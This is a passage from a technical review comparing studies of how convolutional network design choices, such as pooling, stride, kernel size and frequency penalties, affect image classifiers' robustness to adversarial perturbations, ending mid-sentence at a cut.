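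Burkard and Lagesse built their networks in Keras, a software library that by default uses no padding and moves each pooling window by its own width. With these defaults, the networks with stride 2 and with 4 × 4, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 pooling would be impossible if both layers were changed. For example, 4 × 4 pooling reduces the first feature map from 24 to 6 pixels wide, and the second convolution reduces it to 2, which is too small for another 4 × 4 window. Changing only the first layer would make stride 2 possible, but not 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 pooling.

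The next table shows how many values would reach the fully connected layer under three conventions, with the change applied in both layers. In the last convention, each layer is padded so that its output width is its input width divided by the stride, rounded up.

| Setting | Mean distance | No padding, pooling stride equal to window | No padding, pooling stride 2 | Padding in all layers, pooling stride equal to window |
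|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.28 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,136 |
| 3 × 3 pooling | 2.18 | 64 | 576 | 1,024 |
| 4 × 4 pooling | 1.92 | impossible | 256 | 256 |
| 5 × 5 pooling | 1.89 | impossible | 64 | 256 |
| 6 × 6 pooling | 1.84 | impossible | 64 | 64 |
| Stride 2 | 1.60 | impossible | impossible | 256 |

Only the last convention makes every network in the table possible, although Burkard and Lagesse may have used another arrangement, such as different rules for different models. Under either of the last two conventions, going from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 pooling shrinks the input of the fully connected layer by a factor of at least 16. The effect of pooling could therefore come from this smaller input rather than from taking the maximum over a larger area. Each remaining value may affect the classification more, so an attacker may have to change fewer values.

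The loss of values is unlikely to explain everything. If the last convention is the right one, stride 2 and 4 × 4 pooling both leave 256 values, but the mean distance is 1.60 with stride 2 and 1.92 with 4 × 4 pooling. Stride would then increase vulnerability beyond its effect on the final map size, possibly because a strided convolution computes only a quarter of the positions, whereas with max pooling the convolution computes all of them and the pooling keeps the strongest responses.

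A smaller input to the fully connected layer can't explain why small kernels made the network easier to fool. Without padding, smaller kernels leave larger feature maps. The network with 2 × 2 kernels would then pass 2,304 values to that layer, more than twice as many as the control, yet it was easier to fool. With padding, all kernel sizes would give the same number of values.

The receptive field is a more plausible cause. With 2 × 2 pooling at stride 2, each value that reaches the fully connected layer depends on a patch 16 pixels wide with 5 × 5 kernels but only 7 pixels wide with 2 × 2 kernels, which covers a small piece of a digit. The 2 × 2 kernels also limit the first layer. Each has only four weights on a grey image, so the 32 filters can produce at most four linearly independent weighted sums at each position before the bias and the ReLU.

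The argument that small kernels favour high-frequency perturbations only partly fits this result. It predicts the right direction, but Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between architectures in the frequency of perturbations on MNIST.

Theory does not settle the effect of stride either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result for random networks implies that stride gives no protection, but it does not predict a 30% loss. The loss could come from a smaller margin, larger gradients after training, or both, but Burkard and Lagesse did not measure the margin or the gradients.

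### Training and the choice of images

The stopping rule may also have affected the comparison. If training continued until a network reached 98% accuracy, networks that learned more slowly may have trained for longer. The results include neither the training times nor each model's accuracy on clean images. All the models were at least 98% accurate, so none lost much clean accuracy, but one network may have made nearly twice as many errors on clean images as another.

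Training choices had as large an effect as some architectural choices. Burkard and Lagesse kept the control's architecture and changed only the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Two of the six alternatives, RMSProp and Nadam, reduced the mean distance to 1.98 and 2.04, drops of 10 and 8 standard deviations. Both drops were at least as large as the one with 2 × 2 kernels. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, gave 2.16, about the same as 3 × 3 kernels. A researcher who changes both the architecture and the optimiser could therefore easily attribute the effect to the wrong one.

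Later work supports this concern. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size one at a time. Lowering the learning rate, weight decay or momentum, or using larger batches, improved robust accuracy against adversarial examples made on other networks by up to 55% across several training arrangements. For batch size, the improvement began only at 2,048 images. Burkard and Lagesse tested batches of up to 512 images and found that larger ones slightly reduced the mean distance. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a network can resist examples made on other networks and still be easy to attack directly.

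Each changed setting was also tested with only one trained network. The 100 retrained controls show how much the control varies, but a strided network could vary more. Random variation could affect the smaller differences. It is very unlikely to explain the 0.68 gap for stride 2, which would require many times more variation than the control showed.

The standard deviation of 0.03 also doesn't capture variation due to the choice of images, because all the models were tested on the same ten. Burkard and Lagesse selected images that were typical for the control, and these may be less typical for a network with a different stride. A larger random sample of test images would show whether the ranking holds for MNIST as a whole.

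MNIST is an easy dataset. Its digits are mostly black and white, centred, and simple enough for a linear classifier to get about nine in ten right. Coarse sampling could affect photographs differently, since they contain more fine detail and their objects vary in position.

### Borji's replication study on network size

*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) tests whether networks with more parameters are more robust. A network is overparametrised if it has many more parameters than training examples. Borji tried to replicate Madry and colleagues' finding that larger networks withstand attacks better. He also tested a prediction from theoretical work by Bubeck and colleagues, who argue that a network needs many extra parameters to fit its training data with a smooth function.

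Borji trained 26 small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using only unperturbed images. Each result is an average over five training runs, a clear improvement on one network per setting. The networks all have two convolutional layers and fall into five families:

| Family | Kernels | Max pooling | Filters in each layer | Fully connected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 | 10 to 200 | 50 to 200 |
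| II | 3 × 3 | none | 5 to 150 | 10 to 100 |
| III | 2 × 2 | none | 5 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| IV | 4 × 4 | 2 × 2 | 5 to 200 | 10 to 200 |
| V | 5 × 5, with gaps between the weights in the first layer | 2 × 2 | 5 to 200 | 10 to 200 |

In almost all cases, larger networks within a family kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and a 20-step PGD attack, until the gain levelled off. Across all 26 networks, the average of clean and robust accuracy also rose with the number of parameters. However, some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

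Part of this trend comes from the measure, because larger networks were also more accurate on clean images. Borji therefore divided the results by each network's clean accuracy. The trend weakened but did not disappear, so higher clean accuracy does not seem to explain all of it.

Comparing across families is a poor way to test the effect of filter count, because kernel size and pooling also change the number of parameters. For example, families I and II each include a network with 100 filters per layer and 100 fully connected units. For a grayscale image 28 pixels wide, the network with pooling has about 414,000 parameters and the one without has about 5.85 million. If leaving out pooling improves robustness for a reason unrelated to size, a plot of robustness against the number of parameters will make the improvement look like a benefit of size.

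Some pairs of networks do differ in only one setting. In family I, going from 10 to 50 filters changes nothing else. Four pairs in families II and III differ only in kernel size (3 × 3 or 2 × 2) and could have been used to check Burkard and Lagesse's result for small kernels. However, Borji considers only the number of parameters and draws no conclusion about kernel size.

### Podder and Ghosh's hyperparameter study

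Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, also changed one setting at a time. They varied the number of neurons, the dropout rate, the number of output classes and the optimiser, but not kernel size, stride or pooling. Despite the title, the MNIST network they describe has no convolutional layers. It feeds the pixels directly into a fully connected layer of 128 neurons.

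Podder and Ghosh attacked the classifier with FGSM at a budget of 0.1. Accuracy under attack was 9% with 100 neurons, 10.5% with 128 and 13% with 1,000. Random guessing among ten digits gives 10%, so the attack defeated all these networks almost completely. Podder and Ghosh interpret the differences as a slight benefit from more neurons, but a proper comparison would have required a smaller budget or a measurement of adversarial distance.

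The reported data also contain errors. All five losses and all five accuracies for different numbers of neurons are identical to those for different numbers of classes. One accuracy in the dropout experiment is 1.24, which is impossible. The Carlini-Wagner attack left the accuracy on MNIST at 97.7%. The same type of attack succeeded every time for Burkard and Lagesse, so Podder and Ghosh's version probably wasn't working properly.

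Podder and Ghosh also report that better settings raised accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 19% to 59.7%. They got the improved result with an FGSM budget of 0.01, while the only budget they give for the original attack is 0.1. If the original Fashion-MNIST test also used 0.1, the second attack was ten times weaker, which could explain the whole improvement.

### Where the three studies agree

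All three studies report that larger networks are somewhat more robust, but the studies enlarged different parts of the network. Burkard and Lagesse added only filters and found a gain of a few per cent. Borji mostly added filters and fully connected units together and found a gain that levelled off. These two results are compatible and suggest that extra filters improve robustness more in a very narrow network than in one that already has dozens per layer. Podder and Ghosh's result adds little, because their networks had no filters and performed close to chance.

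Neither later study tests stride, and Borji changed pooling only together with other settings, so neither independently checks the two largest architectural effects that Burkard and Lagesse found.

The two studies agree more closely on optimisers. Podder and Ghosh found much higher losses under attack with Adam (8.6) and RMSProp (8.5) than with Adadelta (3.1) and plain gradient descent (3.9). Burkard and Lagesse also measured shorter distances with Adam and RMSProp than with the other two. The losses alone are weak evidence because, unlike the distances, they depend on the scale of the scores. Adam and RMSProp may simply have produced larger scores in Podder and Ghosh's five passes through the training data.

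## Experiments with an enlarged first layer and their cost in clean accuracy

Larger pooling windows made Burkard and Lagesse's digit classifier easier to fool, while enlarging its kernels from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 made no clear difference. Experiments on colour photographs gave almost the opposite result. In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) changed only the first layer of several standard networks, giving it larger kernels, more filters and a wide max pool. With ordinary training, most of these networks became much more robust to very small perturbations but lost clean accuracy.

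### The enlarged layer

The most detailed results are for ResNet20, a 20-layer network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. Its first layer normally has 16 filters with 3 × 3 kernels and no pooling. Suresh and colleagues enlarged the kernels to 15 × 15, raised the number of filters to 256 and added a 5 × 5 max pool with stride 1. They also added a 1 × 1 convolution to the first residual connection because the next block receives 256 channels instead of 16.

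Enlarging the first layer increases its number of weights from 432 to 172,800 and the whole network's parameters from about 272,000 to about 484,000. The new layer alone takes more multiplications per image than the entire original network.

The main tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most one step on its 256-level brightness scale. This is an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 27.0% to 60.0% under a 40-step PGD attack and from 12.4% to 55.1% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%.

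### All eight combinations of the three changes

Suresh and colleagues also trained ResNet20 with every combination of the three changes, which shows how they interact:

| Kernel | Filters | 5 × 5 max pool | PGD accuracy at 1/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 16 | no | 27.22% | 91.26% |
| 3 × 3 | 256 | no | 29.91% | 91.16% |
| 3 × 3 | 16 | yes | 45.37% | 88.35% |
| 3 × 3 | 256 | yes | 49.92% | 89.72% |
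| 15 × 15 | 16 | no | 45.54% | 85.68% |
| 15 × 15 | 256 | no | 40.12% | 86.64% |
| 15 × 15 | 16 | yes | 51.71% | 80.99% |
| 15 × 15 | 256 | yes | 59.93% | 83.09% |

Extra filters alone add only 2.7 points of PGD accuracy. Most of the 256 filters are redundant before the ReLU, because a 3 × 3 kernel on three colour channels has only 27 weights.

A 15 × 15 kernel has 675 weights, so all 256 filters can be independent. With this kernel and no pooling, increasing the number of filters from 16 to 256 lowers PGD accuracy by 5.4 points and raises clean accuracy by 1.0. This may be because 256 filters can keep much of the fine detail that 16 discard. That detail would help the network classify clean images but also give the attacker more to change.

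With pooling, the same extra filters raise PGD accuracy by 8.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.1. Suresh and colleagues suggest that pooling loses detail and that more filters help retain it. This could explain the gain in clean accuracy, but not why extra filters make the large-kernel network more robust with pooling and less robust without it.

The max pool raised PGD accuracy in all four comparisons, by 18 to 20 points in three and by 6 points in the one with 16 large filters. The Lipschitz constant of 5 for this kind of pool therefore poorly predicts its effect here.

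Suresh and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs. In *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet20 networks five times per setting on the same dataset, and the standard deviation in PGD accuracy was mostly about one point. If the variation is similar here, chance is unlikely to explain the 5.4-point drop, but the pool alone and the large kernel alone are practically equal in robustness.

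### What the robustness costs

Compared with the original network, pooling and extra filters together raise PGD accuracy by 22.7 points and lower clean accuracy by 1.5. All three changes together raise PGD accuracy by 32.7 points and lower clean accuracy by 8.2. Adding the large kernel to the other two changes therefore raises PGD accuracy by 10.0 points but lowers clean accuracy by 6.6, a much larger loss per point gained.

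The network with pooling and extra filters is better on both measures than the networks with the pool alone, the large kernel alone, or the large kernel and extra filters. Judging by this table alone, a 3 × 3 kernel is the better choice for someone who can't accept a large loss of clean accuracy. But PGD can overstate robustness. The original network's accuracy was 27.0% under PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack, and Suresh and colleagues do not report an AutoAttack result for pooling and extra filters with 3 × 3 kernels.

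The closest variant with such a result has 5 × 5 kernels. It appears in the supplement to the preprint, *First line of defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2024), which varies one setting of the enlarged layer at a time. The first row is the original ResNet20:

| Kernel | Filters | Max pool | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
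| 3 × 3 | 16 | none | 91.21% | 11.40% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| 5 × 5 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 89.63% | 45.89% | 10.49% | 0.11% |
| 9 × 9 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 87.39% | 53.70% | 19.66% | 0.95% |
| 15 × 15 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 83.34% | 55.23% | 27.12% | 2.97% |
| 15 × 15 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 84.80% | 55.11% | 28.14% | 2.99% |
| 15 × 15 | 256 | 2 × 2 | 86.68% | 55.10% | 22.53% | 1.44% |
| 15 × 15 | 128 | 5 × 5 | 82.58% | 52.55% | 22.94% | 1.79% |
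| 15 × 15 | 64 | 5 × 5 | 82.25% | 49.55% | 20.72% | 1.68% |

With 5 × 5 kernels, the network's accuracy on adversarial examples at 1/255 rises by 34.5 points, while its clean accuracy falls by 1.6. Enlarging the kernels to 15 × 15 adds another 9.3 points of adversarial accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by another 6.3. Most of that 9.3-point gain is reached by 9 × 9, so the largest kernel adds very little at this perturbation size.

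Large kernels are more useful at 2/255, where 5 × 5, 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 kernels give robust accuracies of 10.49%, 19.66% and 27.12%. The best kernel size therefore depends on the size of the perturbations the network has to resist, and so does the best pool size. At 1/255, all three pools give the same robust accuracy, and the 2 × 2 pool has the highest clean accuracy. At 2/255, the 3 × 3 pool is slightly better than the 5 × 5 pool on both measures. Increasing the number of filters from 64 to 256 raises clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy at both perturbation sizes, so it involves no trade-off here.

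None of these gains extend to the standard budget. At 8/255, AutoAttack left every enlarged variant in the table with at most 0.03% accuracy.

Linear interpolation between the tested budgets gives a rough estimate of the median ℓ∞ adversarial distance, counting misclassified images as zero. The median is about 0.5/255 for the original network, 0.9/255 with 5 × 5 kernels and 1.2/255 with the full design. The enlarged layer thus roughly doubles the perturbation needed to make the network misclassify a typical image, but that perturbation is still tiny.

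### The stride of the max pool

Increasing the stride of the 5 × 5 max pool from one to two leaves about a quarter as many values. In ResNet20, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 55.23% to 56.56% at 1/255 and from 27.12% to 29.06% at 2/255, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. In VGG16, an older design with 16 layers and no residual connections, it raised AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 from 56.93% to 60.42% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Suresh and colleagues conclude that coarser downsampling increases robustness.

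Burkard and Lagesse found that a convolution stride of 2 reduced adversarial distance by 30%, which does not contradict the ResNet20 result. A strided max pool, unlike a strided convolution, still uses the responses at every position. ResNet20 also averages each of its last feature maps to a single value, so smaller maps do not shrink the input to its output layer, whereas they probably did in the digit classifier. The two experiments also used different norms and datasets.

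### Results on other networks and datasets

Suresh and colleagues used the same kernel size, number of filters and pool width in several other networks, all with ordinary training. In each cell, the first figure is for the original network and the second for the enlarged layer:

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-100 | 65.3%, 54.9% | 1.0%, 21.6% |
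| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 77.9%, 62.2% | 10.9%, 41.1% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4%, 80.4% | 43.8%, 60.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3%, 87.1% | 42.2%, 62.3% |
| ResNet50 | Tiny ImageNet | 69.7%, 61.0% | 24.1%, 28.1% |

Robustness improved every time, but the accompanying loss of clean accuracy varied widely. EfficientNet-B0 gained 20 points of robustness and lost 5 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ResNet50 gained 4 points of robustness and lost almost 9 of clean accuracy, a loss that outweighs the gain for most purposes. For VGG16, Suresh and colleagues also removed the network's five 2 × 2 max pools to keep the later feature maps from becoming too small, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first layer.

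On the full ImageNet dataset, the enlarged layer did not make an ordinarily trained ResNet50 robust, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, using one-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. The resulting network had 61.7% accuracy on clean images and 53.0% under AutoAttack, apparently at their default budget of 1/255. Their adversarially trained baseline had 64.4% and 1.05%, respectively.

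The 52-point gap is weak evidence about the layer's effect, because the baseline's training almost certainly failed. Lukasik and colleagues trained an unmodified ResNet50 with the same kind of single-step attack and the same public code, and it kept 22.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. A network can't be less robust at 1/255 than at 4/255, so a properly trained baseline should reach at least 22.3% at 1/255. Training on a single-step attack sometimes produces a network that resists only weak attacks. Lukasik and colleagues saw this in a smaller network on CIFAR-10, which kept 52.8% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet baseline shows a similar pattern, with 42.4% under FGSM, 26.2% under PGD and almost nothing under AutoAttack.

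Suresh and colleagues also claim that their layer outperforms adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They compare its 55.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with 36.5% for an adversarially trained ResNet20 from Lukasik and colleagues. But the ResNet20's figure is for a budget of 8/255, where the enlarged layer scores 0%, so the adversarially trained network is far more robust at equal budgets. The comparison also presents the ResNet20's 49.9% accuracy on FGSM-perturbed training images as its accuracy on FGSM-perturbed test images. The enlarged layer could still be worthwhile for small perturbations, but showing this would require comparing it with a network adversarially trained at 1/255.

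### Signs of gradient masking

With the enlarged layer, PGD succeeded slightly less often than FGSM in five networks, which is one of the warning signs of masking:

| Network with enlarged layer | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 59.56% | 59.98% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 43.80% | 44.38% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 62.27% | 63.11% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 64.95% | 66.23% |
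| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | 55.09% | 55.46% |

None of Suresh and colleagues' baselines show this reversal. But the reversal is weak evidence of masking, because Lukasik and colleagues also found it in an unmodified EfficientNet-B0 (53.55% under FGSM, 54.05% under PGD).

The attack's settings may explain this. Both groups used Foolbox, an attack library whose default PGD starts each pixel at a random point within the budget ε and moves it by ε/30 per step. In 40 steps, a pixel can move at most 4ε/3, but crossing the full range takes 2ε. If the gradient's signs never change, a third of the pixels don't reach the best value for the attack, and PGD achieves on average only 8/9 of the change that FGSM makes in one step. PGD would then be the weaker attack on a network that is nearly linear within the budget.

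If this explanation is right, PGD should become the stronger attack at larger budgets, where the network is less linear. The preprint's results fit this. The enlarged ResNet20 kept 36.8% accuracy under PGD and 40.2% under FGSM at 2/255, and 11.0% and 21.8% at 4/255.

The enlarged ResNet20's accuracy was 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack, a better test, than under PGD, while the original network's was 14.6 points lower. The measured gain is therefore larger under AutoAttack, the opposite of what one would expect if masking caused it.

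AutoAttack was not designed for max pooling, though, so the pooling layer could still mask some gradients. An attack that replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation when computing gradients would be a stronger test of the layer.

### Does the layer filter out adversarial noise?

Suresh and colleagues call their layer an adversarial noise filter. They argue that a large kernel reduces noise by averaging over many pixels, and that max pooling removes more of it by downsampling. Similar filtering occurs in adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper examined 71 public robust models and found that the first layer consistently learns filters that can remove part of a perturbation. But according to Lukasik and colleagues, most such filters work by thresholding and are hardly smooth, so they don't support the averaging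 explanation.

To measure filtering, Suresh and colleagues divided the root-mean-square change in the features after the first residual block by the peak pixel value of the input image. They averaged this ratio over the test images and inverted it, so a higher score means a smaller change. The score was 22.7 for the original ResNet20 and 89.9 with all three changes. Across the eight combinations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with PGD accuracy.

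However, the score depends on the scale of the features. Halving all the features and doubling the weights applied to them would double the score without changing any prediction. A robust network may also have more stable features for reasons other than filtering. The score doesn't always rise with robustness. Adding filters to the pooled network with 3 × 3 kernels lowered the score from 65.7 to 61.8, while PGD accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

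Random noise provides clearer evidence. In the preprint's plots, Gaussian noise has no frequency pattern at the input, but only its lowest frequencies remain strong after the enlarged layer. This would be expected if the large kernels had learned to cut off high frequencies, which they can do more sharply than small ones. The accuracy results also fit this explanation. Under noise with a standard deviation of 16/255, accuracy was 11.4, 6.6 and 3.8 points below clean accuracy with 5 × 5, 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 kernels, compared with 18.7 points for the original network.

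An attacker can avoid such a filter by using low frequencies. The same plots show that PGD perturbations against the enlarged network consist mostly of very low frequencies before they reach the first layer. The layer therefore had little high-frequency noise to remove, although Suresh and colleagues treat the low-frequency noise after it as a sign of filtering. The filter probably helps by forcing the attacker to use perturbations that need a larger budget, which would explain why the protection disappears as the budget grows.

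The explanation works less well for the max pool, which does not smooth its input. With 16 filters, adding the pool to the 3 × 3 layer still raised PGD accuracy as much as enlarging the kernel did. The pool may instead increase the margin or make features harder to suppress. Measuring margins and gradients for the eight ResNet20 networks would help separate these causes.

The VGG16 results are also hard to explain by simple noise filtering. The enlarged layer raised the network's AutoAttack accuracy by 16.6 points, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 75.1% to 67.1%, partly because clean accuracy fell by 12 points.

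The first feature map in that network also shrinks from 32 to 20 pixels wide, because the padding stays at one pixel on each side (32 + 2 − 15 + 1 = 20). The layer therefore computes 400 positions instead of 1,024. A pixel in the middle of the image falls in 15 × 15 = 225 windows and a corner pixel in only 4, compared with 9 and 4 for 3 × 3 kernels. The new layer gives much less weight to the edges of the image, which might lower clean accuracy and leaves the attacker fewer useful pixels to change. Seven pixels of padding on each side would keep the map 32 pixels wide and allow a cleaner test of kernel size.

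### Changing the frequencies without enlarging the kernel

Lukasik and colleagues tested the role of frequency more directly, by keeping the size of the kernels and changing only what they learn. They write each kernel as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For a kernel three pixels wide, the patterns in one dimension are

- (1, 1, 1), which is uniform
- (0.87, 0, −0.87), which changes gradually
- (0.5, −1, 0.5), which alternates

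apart from a scale factor. Multiplying one horizontal and one vertical pattern gives the nine patterns of a 3 × 3 kernel. During otherwise ordinary training, a penalty on the loss discourages large weights on the finest patterns. A second penalty applies when the next-coarsest patterns outweigh the uniform one. Both affect only the first third of the network by default.

As a control, they also trained networks with the penalty reversed, so that it discouraged low frequencies. These are the averages over five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 1/255. The last three rows use the same penalty strength or none, and the same version of the method, which filters the input with each pattern and learns how to combine the results:

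| Convolution | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.29% | 30.92% | 10.78% |
| Cosine patterns, no penalty | 91.36% | 32.98% | 11.97% |
| Penalty on high frequencies | 90.54% | 44.42% | 29.14% |
| Penalty on low frequencies | 90.69% | 25.26% | 6.36% |

The two penalties give almost the same clean accuracy, but accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 23 points. The kernels, filters and feature maps are the same size in both networks, so this is strong evidence that relying less on high frequencies makes a network harder to fool on CIFAR-10, at least at this budget. Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments had left that step of the argument unsupported.

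Compared with standard convolutions, the high-frequency penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 18.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.75 points. The enlarged layer with 5 × 5 kernels raised AutoAttack accuracy by 34.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6, a similar ratio of gain to loss. The enlarged layer reaches a higher robust accuracy, but the penalty doesn't require a larger layer. The two might also work together, since the penalty does not depend on a particular kernel size.

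FGSM perturbations of the standard networks were strongest at the highest frequencies, and the penalty shifted them towards lower ones, as the enlarged layer had. The gains were smaller on some other datasets. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised accuracy by at most 3.5 points on photographs of house numbers and 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet, the two datasets where Lukasik and colleagues report that attacks use more low than high frequencies. On ImageNet, AutoAttack at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of their ordinarily trained networks to zero, with or without the penalty.

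Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, let the network learn which filter frequencies to keep, because the useful range may differ between layers. They report better resistance to adversarial perturbations. Other work aims at corruptions such as noise and blur, which are easier to resist than attacks. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the proportions of low-, medium- and high-frequency filters in the first layer hardly affect clean accuracy but can have a relatively large effect on robustness to corruptions. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) defends against corruptions by training the early layers to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it.

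Adversarial training produces some of the same change without a penalty term. Lukasik and colleagues found that it shifts the filters in the first layers towards low frequencies early in training. Their penalty therefore added little to adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 36.1% to 36.5% for ResNet20 and from 34.0% to 36.8% for EfficientNet-B0.

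## Experiments that change how feature maps are shrunk

Strided convolution made a digit classifier easier to fool, while a strided max pool made ResNet20 slightly harder to fool, but those experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of downsampling is better. Other researchers have swapped one kind for another while keeping the data and most of the network fixed. The choice usually changes robust accuracy by a few points in networks trained with strong attacks, but it can determine whether a network trained on FGSM examples has any robustness.

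### Max pooling against strided convolution

Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, studied replacing max pools with strided convolutions followed by ReLUs. A ReLU can reproduce the maximum of two values exactly, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For the four values in a 2 × 2 window, their construction finds the larger value in each of two pairs and then the larger of those two, so it needs two ReLU layers in a row, but a single strided convolution supplies only one. They expected max pooling to be more robust because a small perturbation can change its output only through the largest value in each window.

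They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network that has three 2 × 2 max pools and a final 4 × 4 one. Each figure is an average over three networks with ordinary training:

| Downsampling | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pools | 4.67 | 94.5% | 62.0% | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| Convolutions as wide as the pools they replace | 10.24 | 93.4% | 62.7% | 48.4% | 37.0% |
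| 1 × 1 convolutions in place of the pools | 5.27 | 87.5% | 49.6% | 33.8% | 26.1% |
| Strided convolutions in place of each convolution and pool | 4.93 | 89.2% | 54.9% | 38.9% | 29.5% |

The paper's main text lists 3 × 3 kernels for the second network, but an appendix lists kernels 2 and 4 pixels wide, and only the appendix's sizes reproduce the network's parameter count.

That network matches the max-pooling network but is more than twice its size. The other two are less robust, but they also discard data. Their parameter counts show that both replace the final pool with a 1 × 1 convolution of stride 4, which uses only one of the 16 values in each map. This probably explains part of their lower accuracy on clean images, which accounts for much of the gap under attack. The fully strided network trails the max-pooling network by 5.3 points on clean images and 7.1 points at ε = 0.1.

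Results on LeNet are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the strided version was about as accurate as the max-pooling version at ε = 0.1 (46.0% against 45.6%) and 3 percentage points less accurate at ε = 0.3. On MNIST, replacing 3 × 3 pools with 3 × 3 convolutions lowered accuracy at ε = 2 from 84.9% to 71.1%, although these convolutions use every input value.

The scale of ε is unclear, but it can't be the usual 0 to 1, because the MNIST networks kept about 98% accuracy at ε = 1, where an attacker could turn any image into any other. The larger problem is that Matoba and colleagues used only FGSM, a single-step attack. Max pooling can make this attack less effective by hiding the second-largest value in a window, so some of its advantage may disappear under PGD. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared 20 networks of each type and found both max pooling and strided convolution clearly more vulnerable than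 average pooling.

### Larger maps before the final pool

Many networks end by pooling each feature map to a single value. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, that average pooling resists perturbations better when these last maps are larger. Suppose that noise in the image changes the H × W values of a map by independent random amounts with mean zero, all within a range of width r. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values, then gives

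P(the average changes by γ or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2HWγ²/r²)

If each value can change by up to 1 in either direction, r is 2. The probability that the average changes by 0.5 or more is then at most 27% for a 4 × 4 map and 0.07% for an 8 × 8 map.

Changes do not cancel in this way under max pooling. One large increase is enough to raise the maximum, and a larger map has more values that might increase. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change that grows with map size, but this does not prove that the change itself grows. For maps of 2 × 2 or more, their bound on the expected change exceeds r, which is already the most any value can change. Their noise experiment also fed the networks an all-zero image, which makes every value in a map tie for the maximum. In a real image's feature maps, a small increase in a value far below the maximum does not change the maximum.

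The argument for average pooling applies to noise but not to attacks, because an attacker may be able to push all the values in a map in the same direction. The average then changes as much as each value does, whatever the size of the map, so experiments are needed to show whether larger maps help against attacks.

Xu and colleagues enlarged the maps either by upsampling the image or by lowering a stride. ResNet18 has four stages, and its version for CIFAR-10 uses strides of 1, 2, 2 and 2, which leave 4 × 4 maps at the end. Lowering the second stage's stride to 1 leaves 8 × 8 maps and does not change the number of parameters. They trained the networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. The budget was 8/255 in ℓ∞, and the attack in the table is PGD with 20 steps:

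| Strides | Final maps | Average pooling, clean | Average pooling, PGD | Max pooling, clean | Max pooling, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2 × 2 | 78.53% | 49.05% | 79.36% | 47.30% |
| 1-2-2-2 (standard) | 4 × 4 | 82.56% | 53.50% | 81.49% | 53.29% |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8 × 8 | 84.13% | 55.37% | 81.12% | 52.87% |
| 1-1-1-2 | 16 × 16 | 82.65% | 54.96% | 78.59% | 50.17% |

Robust accuracy is highest with 8 × 8 maps under average pooling and with 4 × 4 maps under max pooling, as expected from the argument. With average pooling, the network with 16 × 16 maps has almost the same clean accuracy as the standard one, and its robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher, so the gain does not depend on lowering clean accuracy.

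However, the size of the final maps can't be the whole explanation, because strides of 1-1-2-2, 1-2-1-2 and 1-2-2-1 all produce 8 × 8 maps but give different results. At 8/255, the attack left the predicted class unchanged for 57.1% of images with 1-1-2-2, 56.5% with 1-2-1-2 and 55.7% with 1-2-2-1, which is no better than the standard network. Removing the stride from an earlier layer helps more, perhaps because more layers then work at full resolution.

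Lower strides helped all four architectures they tried on CIFAR-10:

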